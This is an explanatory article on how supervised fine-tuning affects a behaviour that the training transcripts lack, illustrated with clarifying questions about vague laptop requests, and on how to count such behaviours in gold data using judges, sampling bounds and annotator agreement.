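# Supervised fine-tuning on transcripts that lack the behaviour being measured

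## Fine-tuning on conversations and measuring a behaviour

Most chatbots go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A developer takes a pretrained language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and trains it further on a much smaller set of example conversations. The pretrained model will continue almost any text, but after SFT it answers users in roughly the manner of the examples. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, usually after SFT. In this stage, the model produces its own responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

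Each example conversation is a transcript of the user messages and assistant responses, in order. Training treats the assistant responses as correct, so researchers call them gold responses or, collectively, gold data. The word "gold" is a little misleading, since the model learns to imitate these responses even if nobody has checked that they are good.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, writes the training objective for a dataset of $N$ prompts $x_i$ and responses $y_i$ as

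$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the gold response after the prompt. This quantity, the loss, is low when the model finds the gold responses likely, and training adjusts $\theta$ to bring it down. In a conversation with several exchanges, everything before the response belongs to $x_i$. The sum runs over the responses in the dataset and nothing else, which has consequences for any behaviour that none of them shows.

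Some developers pay people to write gold responses. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, with about 13,000 training prompts in the SFT set (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Others use natural data, meaning transcripts of conversations that people had for their own purposes and not to teach a model a chosen behaviour. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to share their chats, and gathered 1,039,785 conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. They also fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, on the raw logs up to mid-July 2023. On MT-bench, a test of general chat quality graded by GPT-4, the fine-tuned model averaged 6.35, a little above two other open chatbots of the same size (6.13 and 6.26) and well below GPT-3.5 (7.94). Natural data can therefore produce a decent chatbot, but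 an average score gives very little evidence about whether the chatbot shows a particular behaviour.

### From responses to a rate

Suppose a user writes "recommend a laptop" without mentioning a budget or a purpose. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses this example for requests whose goal is clear but whose essential details are missing. A shop assistant would probably ask what the laptop is for. Suppose also that a developer has fine-tuned a model on transcripts containing many such requests, and that every gold response just names a few laptops. The developer wants to know whether the model asks a question before recommending any.

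The target behaviour, which the evaluation measures, is asking first. An *occasion* is a point in a conversation where the target behaviour would be appropriate, and an *occurrence* is a point where the gold response shows it. The imagined dataset has many occasions but no occurrences.

To measure the behaviour, an evaluator collects prompts that call for a question, has the model respond to each, and calculates the share of responses that ask one. Zhang, Bao and colleagues start from 250 complete requests and delete information from them. The vaguest versions contain little more than the topic. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, asked a question first on 5 of the 250 vaguest versions (2.0%). It also asked on 4 of the 250 complete requests (1.6%), where a question would only waste the user's time. Evaluators need both figures, because a model that always asked would score 100% on the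 vague requests.

Labelling can be crude. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, only check whether the response begins with "Clarifying Question:", which works because they trained their models to use that opening. For ordinary prose, evaluators mostly rely on a judge, a language model prompted to label whether a response shows the target behaviour. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, automate the whole procedure. Given a description of a behaviour, one model invents scenarios, another plays the user, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly it shows the behaviour. The "elicitation rate" is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

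Such a rate depends on how accurate the judge is. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and found that their best judge ranked them much as people did (a Spearman correlation of 0.86, where 1 is identical ranking), with the closest agreement at the two ends of the scale. They also found that using a different model to play the user could change the rate substantially. A figure like 2% therefore depends on the prompts and the labelling method as well as the model, so comparing it with a figure from another evaluation is risky.

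The choice of test prompts is more contestable than the labelling. Deleting details from a complete request guarantees that something is missing, but not that a question is the best reply. A response offering three laptops at three prices might suit the user well. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) instead take opening messages from WildChat and train a model to forecast whether the user will soon have to correct or clarify something. Some of the messages they select, such as "I need to remove a heart", call for a question. Others, such as "What causes tailbone pain?", can be given a useful general answer without one. A low rate of clarifying questions is therefore less of a problem when more of the test prompts resemble the tailbone one.

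### Three gaps between the data and the test

If the fine-tuned model seldom asks, the gold data may be the reason, and there are three ways in which they can fall short.

The laptop dataset has a *missing response* gap, meaning that it contains occasions for the behaviour but its gold responses never show it. Question-answering datasets often have the same gap. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, ran a classifier over several popular ones and judged between 16% and more than half of the questions to be underspecified, yet the datasets supply gold answers for them. The developer can fill this gap by rewriting responses, since suitable prompts are already there.

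A different fault is a *missing occasion*, where none of the prompts call for the behaviour. For example, the transcripts might come from a computer shop whose website makes customers enter a budget and a purpose before the chat window opens. Every request for a laptop then includes those details, so every gold response is right to answer without asking for them. Rewriting the responses won't help, because they are already correct. The developer has to find or write new prompts.

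The gap is a *missing setting* when the test puts the model in a kind of situation that never appears in the data. For example, the transcripts might all be plain chat, while the evaluation gives the model access to an ordering system and tells it to buy a laptop. Even a dataset full of clarifying questions would have this gap if the questions all came from chat. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces misbehaviour by Anthropic's Claude 4 models in tests with tools largely to a gap of this kind in their safety training. Multi-turn conversation can also be the missing setting. *LIMA* (2023) reports that its model, fine-tuned on just 1,000 single exchanges, failed to follow the prompt within three interactions in six of ten live conversations.

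### Why natural data leave behaviours out

Transcripts may lack a behaviour because users seldom create an occasion for it. In a sample of 1,000 WildChat conversations, 61.9% of the opening prompts asked for creative writing or similar assistance and only 6.3% for factual information. If a developer wants a model to admit when it does not know a fact, most of these conversations give it no occasion to do so. Occasions for clarifying questions are more common. Zhang, Bao and colleagues examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. The shortage of clarifying questions in the running example therefore comes from the responses.

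Those responses mostly come from older models. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced the replies in 76% of WildChat conversations, and versions of GPT-4 produced the rest. The collection has since grown, but GPT-3.5 still accounts for 34.9% of the selection that *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) analyses, and GPT-4.1 Mini accounts for 8.5%. Shaikh and colleagues found that the assistants in such logs rarely ask for clarification, so a model that imitates them faithfully will rarely ask for it either.

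A developer can keep the natural prompts and replace the responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of models, describes an SFT set for the 7B reasoning model with about 2.27 million prompts, of which 83,054 come from WildChat. DeepSeek R1, a newer model than GPT-3.5, generated new responses to the WildChat prompts. This replaces GPT-3.5's tendencies with R1's, which supplies the missing behaviour only if R1 asks questions where GPT-3.5 did not.

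People who write gold responses can leave the behaviour out too. OpenAI asked its InstructGPT contractors to do their best to infer what the user wanted, and to skip inputs where the task was very unclear. As a result, moderately vague prompts tend to receive a good guess, while very vague ones, where a clarifying question would be most useful, receive no gold response.

Filters do similar damage. The Olmo 3 team classified WildChat prompts by topic, removed or thinned out image requests and excessive greetings, and reported that this improved the model's behaviour. It also leaves fewer prompts where the model could tell a user that it cannot draw. Zhang, Bao and colleagues started with over 100,000 real queries and discarded about 6% because they had too little detail to work with, so even a benchmark of vague queries lacks some of the vaguest. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*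 (2026), a study of WildChat, excluded conversations that ended in an immediate refusal or were too ambiguous to categorise. The study used this filter for analysis, but a developer who used it to build an SFT set would lose many refusals and many of the clearest occasions for a clarifying question.

Short transcripts can hide the value of a clarifying question, which helps only once the user has replied and the assistant has used the reply. About 59% of WildChat conversations consist of a single exchange. On its own, "What is your budget?" looks unhelpful, and someone selecting training examples might well discard it. Zhang, Knox and Choi speculate that annotators who judge only the next message prefer a complete but presumptuous answer over a clarifying question. Their point concerns preference data, which developers use after SFT, but the same reasoning applies to anyone who selects SFT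 responses one at a time. They propose letting annotators answer the question and read the assistant's next response before choosing. Most training pipelines still treat question answering as a single step from query to answer, according to *When and What to Ask* (2026).

Transcripts can also leave out the consequences of a wrong guess. Among WildChat users with several conversations, Shaikh and colleagues found that 10.7% of sessions were restarts, in which the user repeated or corrected an instruction from the previous half hour. The user's follow-up is then in a new transcript, and the old one, which ends with the wrong guess, looks successful.

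### Why a validation split does not reveal the gap

Developers normally hold back part of their data, the validation set, and compute the loss on it after training. This is a good way to check whether the model has merely memorised the training transcripts, but it can't detect what is missing from the whole collection.

The laptop dataset has 1,000 vague requests and no clarifying questions, so a random tenth held out for validation contains about 100 vague requests and no clarifying questions. A model that always recommends a laptop straight away fits this validation set well. A model that had learned to ask clarifying questions would do worse. If half of its probability went to questions, and the relative probabilities of its answers stayed the same, its loss on each response to a vague request would rise by $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A developer who picked the version with the lowest validation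 loss would therefore be selecting against the behaviour. With a missing occasion or a missing setting, the loss would not change for this reason, because no validation transcript would be relevant to the behaviour.

More careful splitting does not change this. OpenAI split the InstructGPT data by user, so that nobody's prompts appeared in both training and validation. That guards against near-duplicates from the same customer, but the same contractors, following the same instructions about unclear inputs, could still have written the responses in both sets. In the main test in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, people rated the model's responses to prompts from new customers. Unlike the loss, these ratings can reward a well-placed question even if no gold response contains one. But the prompts still came from the same source as the training prompts, so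 an occasion or setting missing from that source would also be missing from the test.

An experiment in *WildChat* gives some idea of how much a low loss owes to familiarity with the source. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama-2 7B on several conversation datasets, using 70% of the data for training and 30% for validation, and measured how well each copy predicted the opening user prompts in the others. The copy trained on WildChat had the lowest loss on two of the other collections, Open Assistant and ShareGPT, except for the copies trained on those same collections. (They modelled user messages here, not assistant responses.)

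Validation loss can also be a poor measure of response quality when the transcripts aren't missing any behaviour. OpenAI's SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, as measured by validation loss. The team still trained for 16 passes because human raters preferred the responses of models trained for longer.

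## What the training loss does to a behaviour it never sees

Asking a question raises the validation loss on the laptop dataset because it raises the training loss in the same way. The dataset is simple enough that we can work out how this changes the behaviour during training.

The formula in the previous section treats each gold response as one unit. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, writes out the loss for a single response token by token, a token being a word or word fragment:

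$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$$

Here $y_l$ is the $l$-th token of the response and $y_{<l}$ is the tokens before it. Following all the tokens at once gets complicated, so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, analyses only the first one. This suits clarifying questions fairly well, because a reply's opening, such as "What" or "Here are", probably shows whether it will ask a question. So suppose the model makes a single choice at every vague request, asking with probability $q$ or answering with probability $1-q$.

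### Suppression when every gold response answers

The model gives each option a score, called a logit, and turns the two scores into probabilities:

$$q = \frac{e^{z_{\text{ask}}}}{e^{z_{\text{ask}}} + e^{z_{\text{ans}}}}$$

If the gold response answers, the loss is $-\log(1-q)$. The derivative of this loss with respect to each logit is the model's probability for that option minus the target, which is 1 for the gold option and 0 for the other. (This is a standard result, and Ren's analysis starts from it.) For the two options it gives

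$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{\text{ask}}} = q, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{\text{ans}}} = (1-q) - 1 = -q$$

Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its derivative. With a step size of $\eta$, one "answer" example lowers the logit of "ask" by $\eta q$ and raises the logit of "answer" by the same amount. The drop in the "ask" logit is therefore proportional to the model's current probability of asking.

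Take a model that starts at $q = 0.10$, and let $\eta = 1$ to keep the arithmetic visible:

| "Answer" examples so far | Probability of asking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 5.0% |
| 45 | 1.0% |
| 495 | 0.1% |

The odds against asking start at 9 to 1 and increase by about 2 with each example, so $q$ is roughly $1/(10+2n)$ after $n$ examples. Halving the rate from 10% to 5% takes five examples, but halving it from 1% to 0.5% takes fifty. With a smaller step size, each halving would take more examples, but the number needed would still grow as the rate fell.

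Now suppose that $k$ of $n$ identical vague requests have gold responses that ask a question. Each of these responses raises the logit of "ask" by $\eta(1-q)$, while each of the others lowers it by $\eta q$. The changes balance when $k(1-q) = (n-k)q$, which gives $q = k/n$ and also minimises the total loss. With 20 questions in 1,000 requests, the model settles at 2%. At that point, each question raises the logit by $0.98\eta$, and the 49 answers for every question lower it by $0.02\eta$ each. With no questions, nothing raises the logit, and the best fit is $q = 0$.

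Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) prove the general version in *LLM Biases* for recommender systems built on transformers, the architecture behind most language models. In each context, the best-fitting prediction gives each outcome a probability equal to its observed frequency. If an outcome never occurs, the fit keeps improving as its logit falls towards minus infinity, so training can bring its predicted probability close to zero but never exactly to zero.

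### An undetermined result when no occasion occurs

The computer shop's transcripts, by contrast, contain no vague requests, so $k/n$ is $0/0$. The proof by Han and colleagues assumes that every context occurs at least once, so it doesn't apply. The loss has no term for a vague request, so two models with the same training loss could respond to one in opposite ways. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) states that the training objective by definition underspecifies performance on data from a different distribution. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, makes the same point about imitation, where the model learns to copy the expert's path but not what to do in a situation that matches no example.

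Fine-tuning can still change what happens at a vague request, because the same parameters produce the responses to every prompt. Ren derives a formula for how one training example changes the model's predictions on another prompt. With only two options it shrinks to

$$\Delta z(c) \approx -\eta \, \kappa(c, x) \, q(x)$$

where $x$ is a complete request whose gold response answers, $c$ is a vague request outside the data, and $z$ is the logit of "ask" minus the logit of "answer". The factor $\kappa(c, x)$ measures how far the two prompts depend on the same parameters in the same way. (It is the dot product of the gradients of $z$ at the two prompts.) If it is near zero, training on $x$ leaves $c$ alone. Ren illustrates this with handwritten digits: one update on an image of a 4 also made the label "4" more likely for an image of a 9, but had almost no effect on an image of a 0.

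The formula gives some reason to expect little suppression in the shop's case, because the push is proportional to $q(x)$, the probability of asking on a *complete* request, which is usually small to begin with. Qwen3.5-27B asked on only 1.6% of complete requests in the test described earlier.

The two-option model treats all answers as one option, but the shop's model is also learning particular answers. If every gold response opens with "Here are three laptops within your budget", training will keep raising the probability of that opening until it is nearly certain, and some of the increase may carry over to conversations with customers who never gave a budget. Ren found something like this in models of 0.4 to 3 billion parameters. During SFT, the probability of a gold response rose steadily given its own prompt, and more slowly given other training prompts where it made no sense.

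The result therefore depends on how much carries over and on the pretraining prior, meaning what the model would tend to do from pretraining alone. In published experiments, behaviour on new prompts has sometimes followed the prior and sometimes the fine-tuning data. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models on only poems and found that they still wrote recipes when asked for them, and kept to verse only for requests resembling the training prompts. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained Llama-2 7B on multiple-choice questions. Where the pretrained model knew little about the subject, half the gold answers were B and half were C. On new questions, the less the model knew, the closer its predictions came to half B and half C, whatever the right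 answer was. A difference in $\kappa$ would explain the different results, because Kang and colleagues' new questions came from the same source as their training questions, whereas a recipe has little in common with a poem.

Chance can also affect the behaviour. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), researchers pretrained a language model five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the order of the examples. The resulting models differed substantially in how much they relied on stereotypes as shortcuts, even though nothing in the training objective favoured one model over another.

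If the responses are missing from the transcripts, the rate of asking should fall in every run, whatever its starting level, and fall further with more training. If the occasions are missing, the rate may fall, rise or stay the same, and the result may differ between runs. The same is true of a missing setting, since the loss has no term for that either.

A developer who measures the rate only after fine-tuning can't tell whether the data suppressed asking or didn't determine how often the model asks. The developer also needs the rate before fine-tuning, and even the comparison is uninformative if the model rarely asked to begin with. At a starting rate of 2%, the initial push against asking is a fifth as strong as at 10%, and a final rate of 1% would be unsurprising whether or not the data suppressed asking.

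### How real training departs from the simple model

Real training stops long before any probability reaches zero. A developer who makes one short pass over a small dataset may stop near the top of the table, with the behaviour weakened but still present. Stopping early does less to preserve the behaviour if the data contain a few questions. Developers usually stop when the average loss levels off, and Han and colleagues point out that rare outcomes contribute so little to the average that they may still be under-trained at that point. A model trained on a dataset with questions in 2% of its responses could then ask questions less often than that.

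The $k/n$ result also assumes that the model can adjust each context separately, as if it kept a table with one row per prompt. Han and colleagues present this as a best case and don't claim that transformers work that way. Many developers train only a small adapter, a set of extra weights added to a frozen model, which leaves less room to treat similar prompts differently. The model's rate of asking questions on vague laptop requests may then reflect its rate on similar prompts. If the same dataset includes tutoring sessions full of questions, some of the asking may carry over to laptop requests and weaken the suppression.

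There is some direct evidence that updates affect more than the task being trained. Chopra fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on four separate tasks, and used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable features. Training on each task disturbed features unrelated to it. However, disturbing a feature doesn't necessarily change behaviour, and we can't tell from the formula alone which behaviours a given dataset will disturb.

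The downward push may not show at first. Ren tracked the probabilities of several kinds of alternative response during SFT. Ungrammatical strings became steadily less likely, as expected from the simple model. Rephrasings of the gold response at first became more likely because they resembled it, then less likely once the model had nearly finished learning it. A clarifying question is a fluent, polite reply on the right topic, so its probability might well rise and fall in the same way. A developer who checked the asking rate after a few hundred steps could then find it slightly up and wrongly conclude that the data were harmless.

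### Learning by overhearing

The gold responses so far have all been of one kind. Madureira and Schlangen (2024), in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear*, argue that supervised learning has trouble with clarifying questions even when people ask many of them. In their example, Alice tells Bob that magpies are building a nest outside, and Bob replies "Building what?" Someone else might have said "Awesome!" Bob's reply depended on what he had heard and understood, but a corpus contains only the words, and only one person's reaction at each point. A model trained on the corpus is like an overhearer, who has to guess why other people said what they did.

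Madureira and Schlangen repeat related objections that Rieser and Lemon raised in 2011. Text does not show how uncertain the speakers were. Training treats each reply as an isolated data point, although it is a step in a sequence. Training also gives the model no information about what would have happened if the speaker had replied differently.

Madureira and Schlangen ran a small pilot to see how predictable the decision to ask for clarification is. They used CoDraw, a game in which one player describes a scene and another rebuilds it from clip art. Three annotators read 90 points from recorded games and decided whether they would ask at each one. The original player had asked at half of them. The annotators' decisions had an average F1 score of 0.51 against the original player's (F1 combines the share of their questions that matched the original ones with the share of the original questions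 that they reproduced). The annotators also disagreed with each other, and the share of points at which they would ask ranged from 36% to 85%. Their agreement was 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and including the original player lowered it to 0.02.

An F1 of 0.51 is below the 0.67 that an annotator would have scored by asking every time. Madureira and Schlangen call the results preliminary, which is appropriate given that they had three annotators from a convenience sample. They suggest separating the *potential* for clarification, which lies in the utterance, from the *need* for it, which lies in the listener. A transcript gives reasonable evidence of the potential but very little of the need. If they are right, a model cannot learn when to ask by imitating transcripts, however many there are.

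Training uses many transcripts, however. If a thousand people hear roughly the same remark and 300 of them ask, the best fit is $q = 0.30$, even though each transcript records a single reaction. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) states the general result that the prediction that minimises the expected loss is the true distribution of what comes next, although limited data and imperfect training keep real models from reaching it. A useful approximation doesn't always need an enormous sample. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024) uses about 200 samples in place of an unknown distribution, and in Kang and colleagues' half-B, half-C result, a real model reproduced the proportions in its data.

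This reply holds for how often the model asks, but not for when it asks. A model that has learned $q = 0.30$ asks at random 30% of the time, whereas the 300 people asked because they hadn't understood. If the developer always takes the model's most likely option, as many evaluations do, the model never asks.

Supervised learning can do much better when the prompt shows the reason for asking. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, trained a small adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on shopping dialogues in which the customer refers to an object and the prompt lists every object they could mean. A program that knew the right object supplied the gold decision at each turn. Before training, the model asked something in 51.9% of the dialogues that needed no question, mostly offers of further help, and failed to ask in 73.9% of those that needed one. After SFT, it asked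 in all of the ambiguous dialogues and none of the unambiguous ones. The task made this easy, because the prompt listed exactly one object in each unambiguous dialogue. Still, the result shows that the overhearing problem comes from human transcripts, where the reasons for asking are hidden, rather than from SFT itself.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy's scoring deducts 1 point for a wrong answer and only 0.1 for a question, but the SFT loss penalizes a needless question and a wrong answer equally, as departures from the gold decision. So changing the deduction for a question would not change what the model learns.

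Adding more examples does not help when none of them contains the behaviour. Finding no questions in the replies to 1,000 vague requests is good evidence that the source's true rate of asking is below about 0.3%. More transcripts from the same source would confirm this and push the model's rate closer to zero, but they would not show when a question would have helped the user.

Madureira and Schlangen see reinforcement learning as a possible solution, because the model then takes part in the conversation and observes the results of its questions. But training can only reinforce questions that the model produces. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's version samples four attempts per prompt. If the model opens 10% of its attempts with a question, at least one of the four will do so on about a third of prompts. If SFT has already reduced the rate to 0.1%, at least one will do so on about one prompt in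 250.

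## How to count a behaviour in gold data

SFT can suppress clarifying questions or leave them undetermined, depending on how many occasions for a question the transcripts contain and how often the gold response asks one on those occasions. A developer can estimate both numbers before training. The method is simple, but when a behaviour is rare, labelling errors can easily outnumber the real cases even if the error rate is low.

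### Writing the definition

Some responses are hard to label under a definition like "asks a clarifying question". When a user wants a laptop, "What will you use it for?" clearly counts and "Anything else I can help with?" doesn't. It is harder to label a response that recommends three laptops and then asks about the budget, one that says "Tell me your budget and I'll narrow it down", which has no question mark, or one that says "I'll assume this is for office work", which resolves the ambiguity without asking. The developer should decide each of these cases before counting and write the decision down with an example. The definition also has to match the one in the evaluation. If the evaluation measures asking *before* recommending, a budget question after three recommendations doesn't count.

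Definitions borrowed from other papers also need checking. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, distinguish a clarification request, which checks what the speaker meant, from a follow-up, which asks for more about something already understood. They recommend a quick test from earlier work, which is to put "O.K." in front of the question. If the result sounds awkward, the question is probably a clarification. "O.K. Do you mean the 13-inch one?" sounds a little odd. "O.K. What's your budget?" sounds natural, so the test makes it a follow-up. A developer who used this definition of clarification unchanged would not count the budget question, which is the most useful one in the laptop example.

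Some responses will be borderline under any definition. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, studied models that refuse harmless requests, and had their judge put partial refusals and overly cautious answers in a separate class, "pseudo-compliance". With a class like this, the developer can report the count with and without the borderline cases.

### Choosing the unit

The unit of counting can be a token, a turn (one assistant response) or a whole transcript, and the choice greatly changes the figure. Suppose 100 transcripts have ten responses each, and 20 of the transcripts contain one clarifying question each. Clarifying questions then occur in 20% of transcripts but only 2% of responses. If each question is 15 tokens long and the average response is 300, the questions make up 0.1% of response tokens.

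For clarifying questions, the response is usually the best unit to count, because the evaluation also labels responses. Each response needs a yes-or-no label for the target behaviour. Shaikh and Gligorić's team gave every message one label, for its most relevant act. This suited their comparison, but it can miss a question in a message that mainly does something else.

Labellers still have to read what came before a response, since "What's your budget?" clarifies nothing if the user gave a budget two messages earlier. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found this problem in a judge that checked a coffee brand's ordering assistant. The judge could often catch a reply in the wrong language, which is visible in a single turn, but it rarely caught an item the assistant had wrongly added to the order, which requires comparing turns.

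### Counting occasions as well as occurrences

A count of occurrences needs a denominator. Zhao (2026) discusses the same problem for language learners in *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence*. English speakers hardly ever say "She explained him the story". A learner who never hears it could conclude that the grammar forbids it, but perhaps people seldom need to express that meaning, or they prefer "She explained the story to him".

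In Zhao's example, speakers use a permitted expression on 21% of the occasions when someone is listening. The meaning might come up on 35% of those occasions, with speakers choosing the expression in 60% of those cases, or it might come up on 70%, with speakers choosing the expression in 30%. Counting uses of the expression gives only the product of these two rates, and Zhao proves that collecting more uses never separates them. The two rates can be estimated separately if the data also records whether the meaning came up on each occasion.

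The equivalent in gold data might be a set in which 2% of responses ask a clarifying question. Perhaps 2% of the prompts are vague and all of those get a question. Or perhaps 40% are vague and one in twenty of those gets a question, in which case the simple model of the previous section would settle at asking on 5% of vague prompts. A model would learn very different behaviour from these two datasets, even though the 2% figure is the same for both.

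Annotators should label occasions from the conversation up to the response, with the gold response hidden, because a fluent answer makes the guess behind it look reasonable. They will probably disagree more about occasions than about occurrences, since annotators in Madureira and Schlangen's pilot had little agreement on when to ask. A concrete criterion, such as "the user has given neither a budget nor a purpose", is easier to apply than "a question would help", although it will include some requests that should be answered directly.

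### Searching, judging and checking by hand

An SFT set can be too large to read, so the count usually starts with a broad keyword search. For clarifying questions, the keywords might include the question mark, "could you tell me", "let me know" and "which of these". Lawyers use similar lists to find documents protected by legal privilege. *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms* (2019) tested a list that matched about 2.5 million documents. The list found 94.74% of the privileged documents, but only 20.39% of its matches were privileged. For nearly a third of the terms, less than 1% of the matches were privileged. Together, those terms found only 1.09% of the privileged documents, so a developer can drop terms like these and miss few examples of the behaviour.

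In the second pass, a judge labels the matched responses using the written definition and its borderline examples. The examples help: in *Grounding Gaps*, GPT-4 confused follow-ups and clarifications much less often once its prompt contained some. The judge should also label a random sample of the responses that no keyword matched. A developer with enough money can have it label every response, but this can be far more expensive than sampling. *SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for counting records that meet a plain-language criterion, puts the cost of judging more than 500,000 records at about 1,100 times that of an estimate from a sample of at most 1,000.

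People then check a random sample of the flagged responses and another of the unflagged ones. The flagged sample shows what share of detections are real. The unflagged sample gives what *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) calls elusion, the share of real cases among the items the search left out. A low elusion can still mean many missed cases. In *SignalCount*, a fast classifier scored about 1.37 million pairs of record and criterion too low to count, but the system's main judge had accepted 0.42% of them, or roughly 5,800. That was few compared with the roughly 148,000 pairs the judge accepted in all. But if a behaviour has only a few hundred real cases, an unflagged set of 1.37 million could contain all of them.

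Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that people who evaluate their own searches have an incentive to draw a small sample of unflagged items, because a smaller sample is less likely to reveal something they missed. A developer who hopes to report that a behaviour is absent has the same incentive, so it is better to fix the sample size in advance.

A fault in the pipeline can also produce a zero. In the ordering-assistant study, an automatic gate failed none of 100 conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. However, its score sheet had only three categories, none of which suited most of the defects, and the gate ignored the scores anyway. A developer can test for such faults by planting 50 responses that ask a question and checking how many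 are included in the final count.

### Measuring agreement between annotators

At least two people should independently label some of the same responses, and the developer should report how well they agree. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading when the behaviour is rare. For example, two annotators who each label a random 2% of responses "question" will agree about 96% of the time, almost always on "no question".

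Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Zhang and colleagues had two annotators look for defects in 80 ordering conversations. One found 15 and the other found 9, of which 8 were the same. They therefore agreed on 72 conversations, or 90%. By chance they would have agreed on 74%, because both usually marked "no defect":

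$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} \approx 0.61$$

With so few defects, the estimate is rough, and its 95% interval ran from 0.33 to 0.83. Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one annotator had overlooked. This suggests that a single annotator is likely to undercount a rare behaviour. A low kappa doesn't necessarily mean that the definition is bad, so the disagreements need to be read. Kappa should be calculated from the labels the annotators gave before discussing them, as it was here.

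### What a count of zero allows

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 transcripts at random from a set of 100,000 and finds no clarifying question in any of them. If a fraction $p$ of all transcripts contained one, the probability of drawing $n$ without any would be $(1-p)^n$. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, solve for the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to a chosen level. At 5%, which gives a 95% upper bound, the result is

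$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For $n = 1{,}000$ the bound is 0.299%, so the full set could still contain about 300 transcripts with a clarifying question. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the $3/n$ version to surgeons, some of whom were reporting complication rates of zero after a limited number of operations.

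The 95% means that if the true rate were above the 0.3% bound, a sample would contain no instances of the behaviour less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.3%, because that probability also depends on what the developer believed before sampling.

The formula also gives the sample size needed for a chosen bound. Showing that fewer than 0.1% of transcripts contain a question takes 2,995 transcripts without one. A bound of 0.01% takes about 30,000, and at that size it may be easier to run the judge on the whole set. Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues add that drawing without replacement makes a sample with no questions slightly less likely than the formula assumes, so the bound is conservative. If the developer labels all 100,000 transcripts, only labelling errors remain.

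The same bound applies to the hand check of unflagged responses. If annotators read 300 of 90,000 and find no missed question, 1% of the unflagged responses, or about 900, could still contain one.

For the rate of asking, $n$ should be the number of occasions, so it excludes transcripts without a vague request. If 400 of the 1,000 sampled transcripts each contain one vague request, and none of the 400 gold responses contains a clarifying question, the 95% upper bound on the rate of asking per occasion is about 0.75%.

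The computer shop's transcripts contain no occasions for asking, so the rate of asking is undefined. The formula gives no bound either, since $(1-p)^0 = 1$ for every $p$ below 1. The developer can, however, bound how often occasions occur. If 1,000 sampled transcripts contain none, then fewer than about 0.3% of transcripts contain one, which again allows up to 300 in the full set.

### Judge errors and rare behaviours

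*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking two questions about any zero: how many patients the researchers studied, and how thoroughly they looked. The sampling bound deals only with the first. For gold data, the thoroughness of the search comes down to the judge's two error rates. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real occurrences that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of other responses that it flags wrongly. (Specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate.)

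If 10 of 10,000 responses ask a clarifying question, a judge with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate flags 8 of those 10, plus about 100 of the other 9,990. The measured rate is then about 1.08%, although the true rate is 0.1% and only 8 of the roughly 108 flags are correct.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that any judge that makes false positives gives a raw figure that is too high when the true rate is low enough, because the wrong flags then outnumber the misses. For the judge in this example, this happens when the true rate is below about 4.8%.

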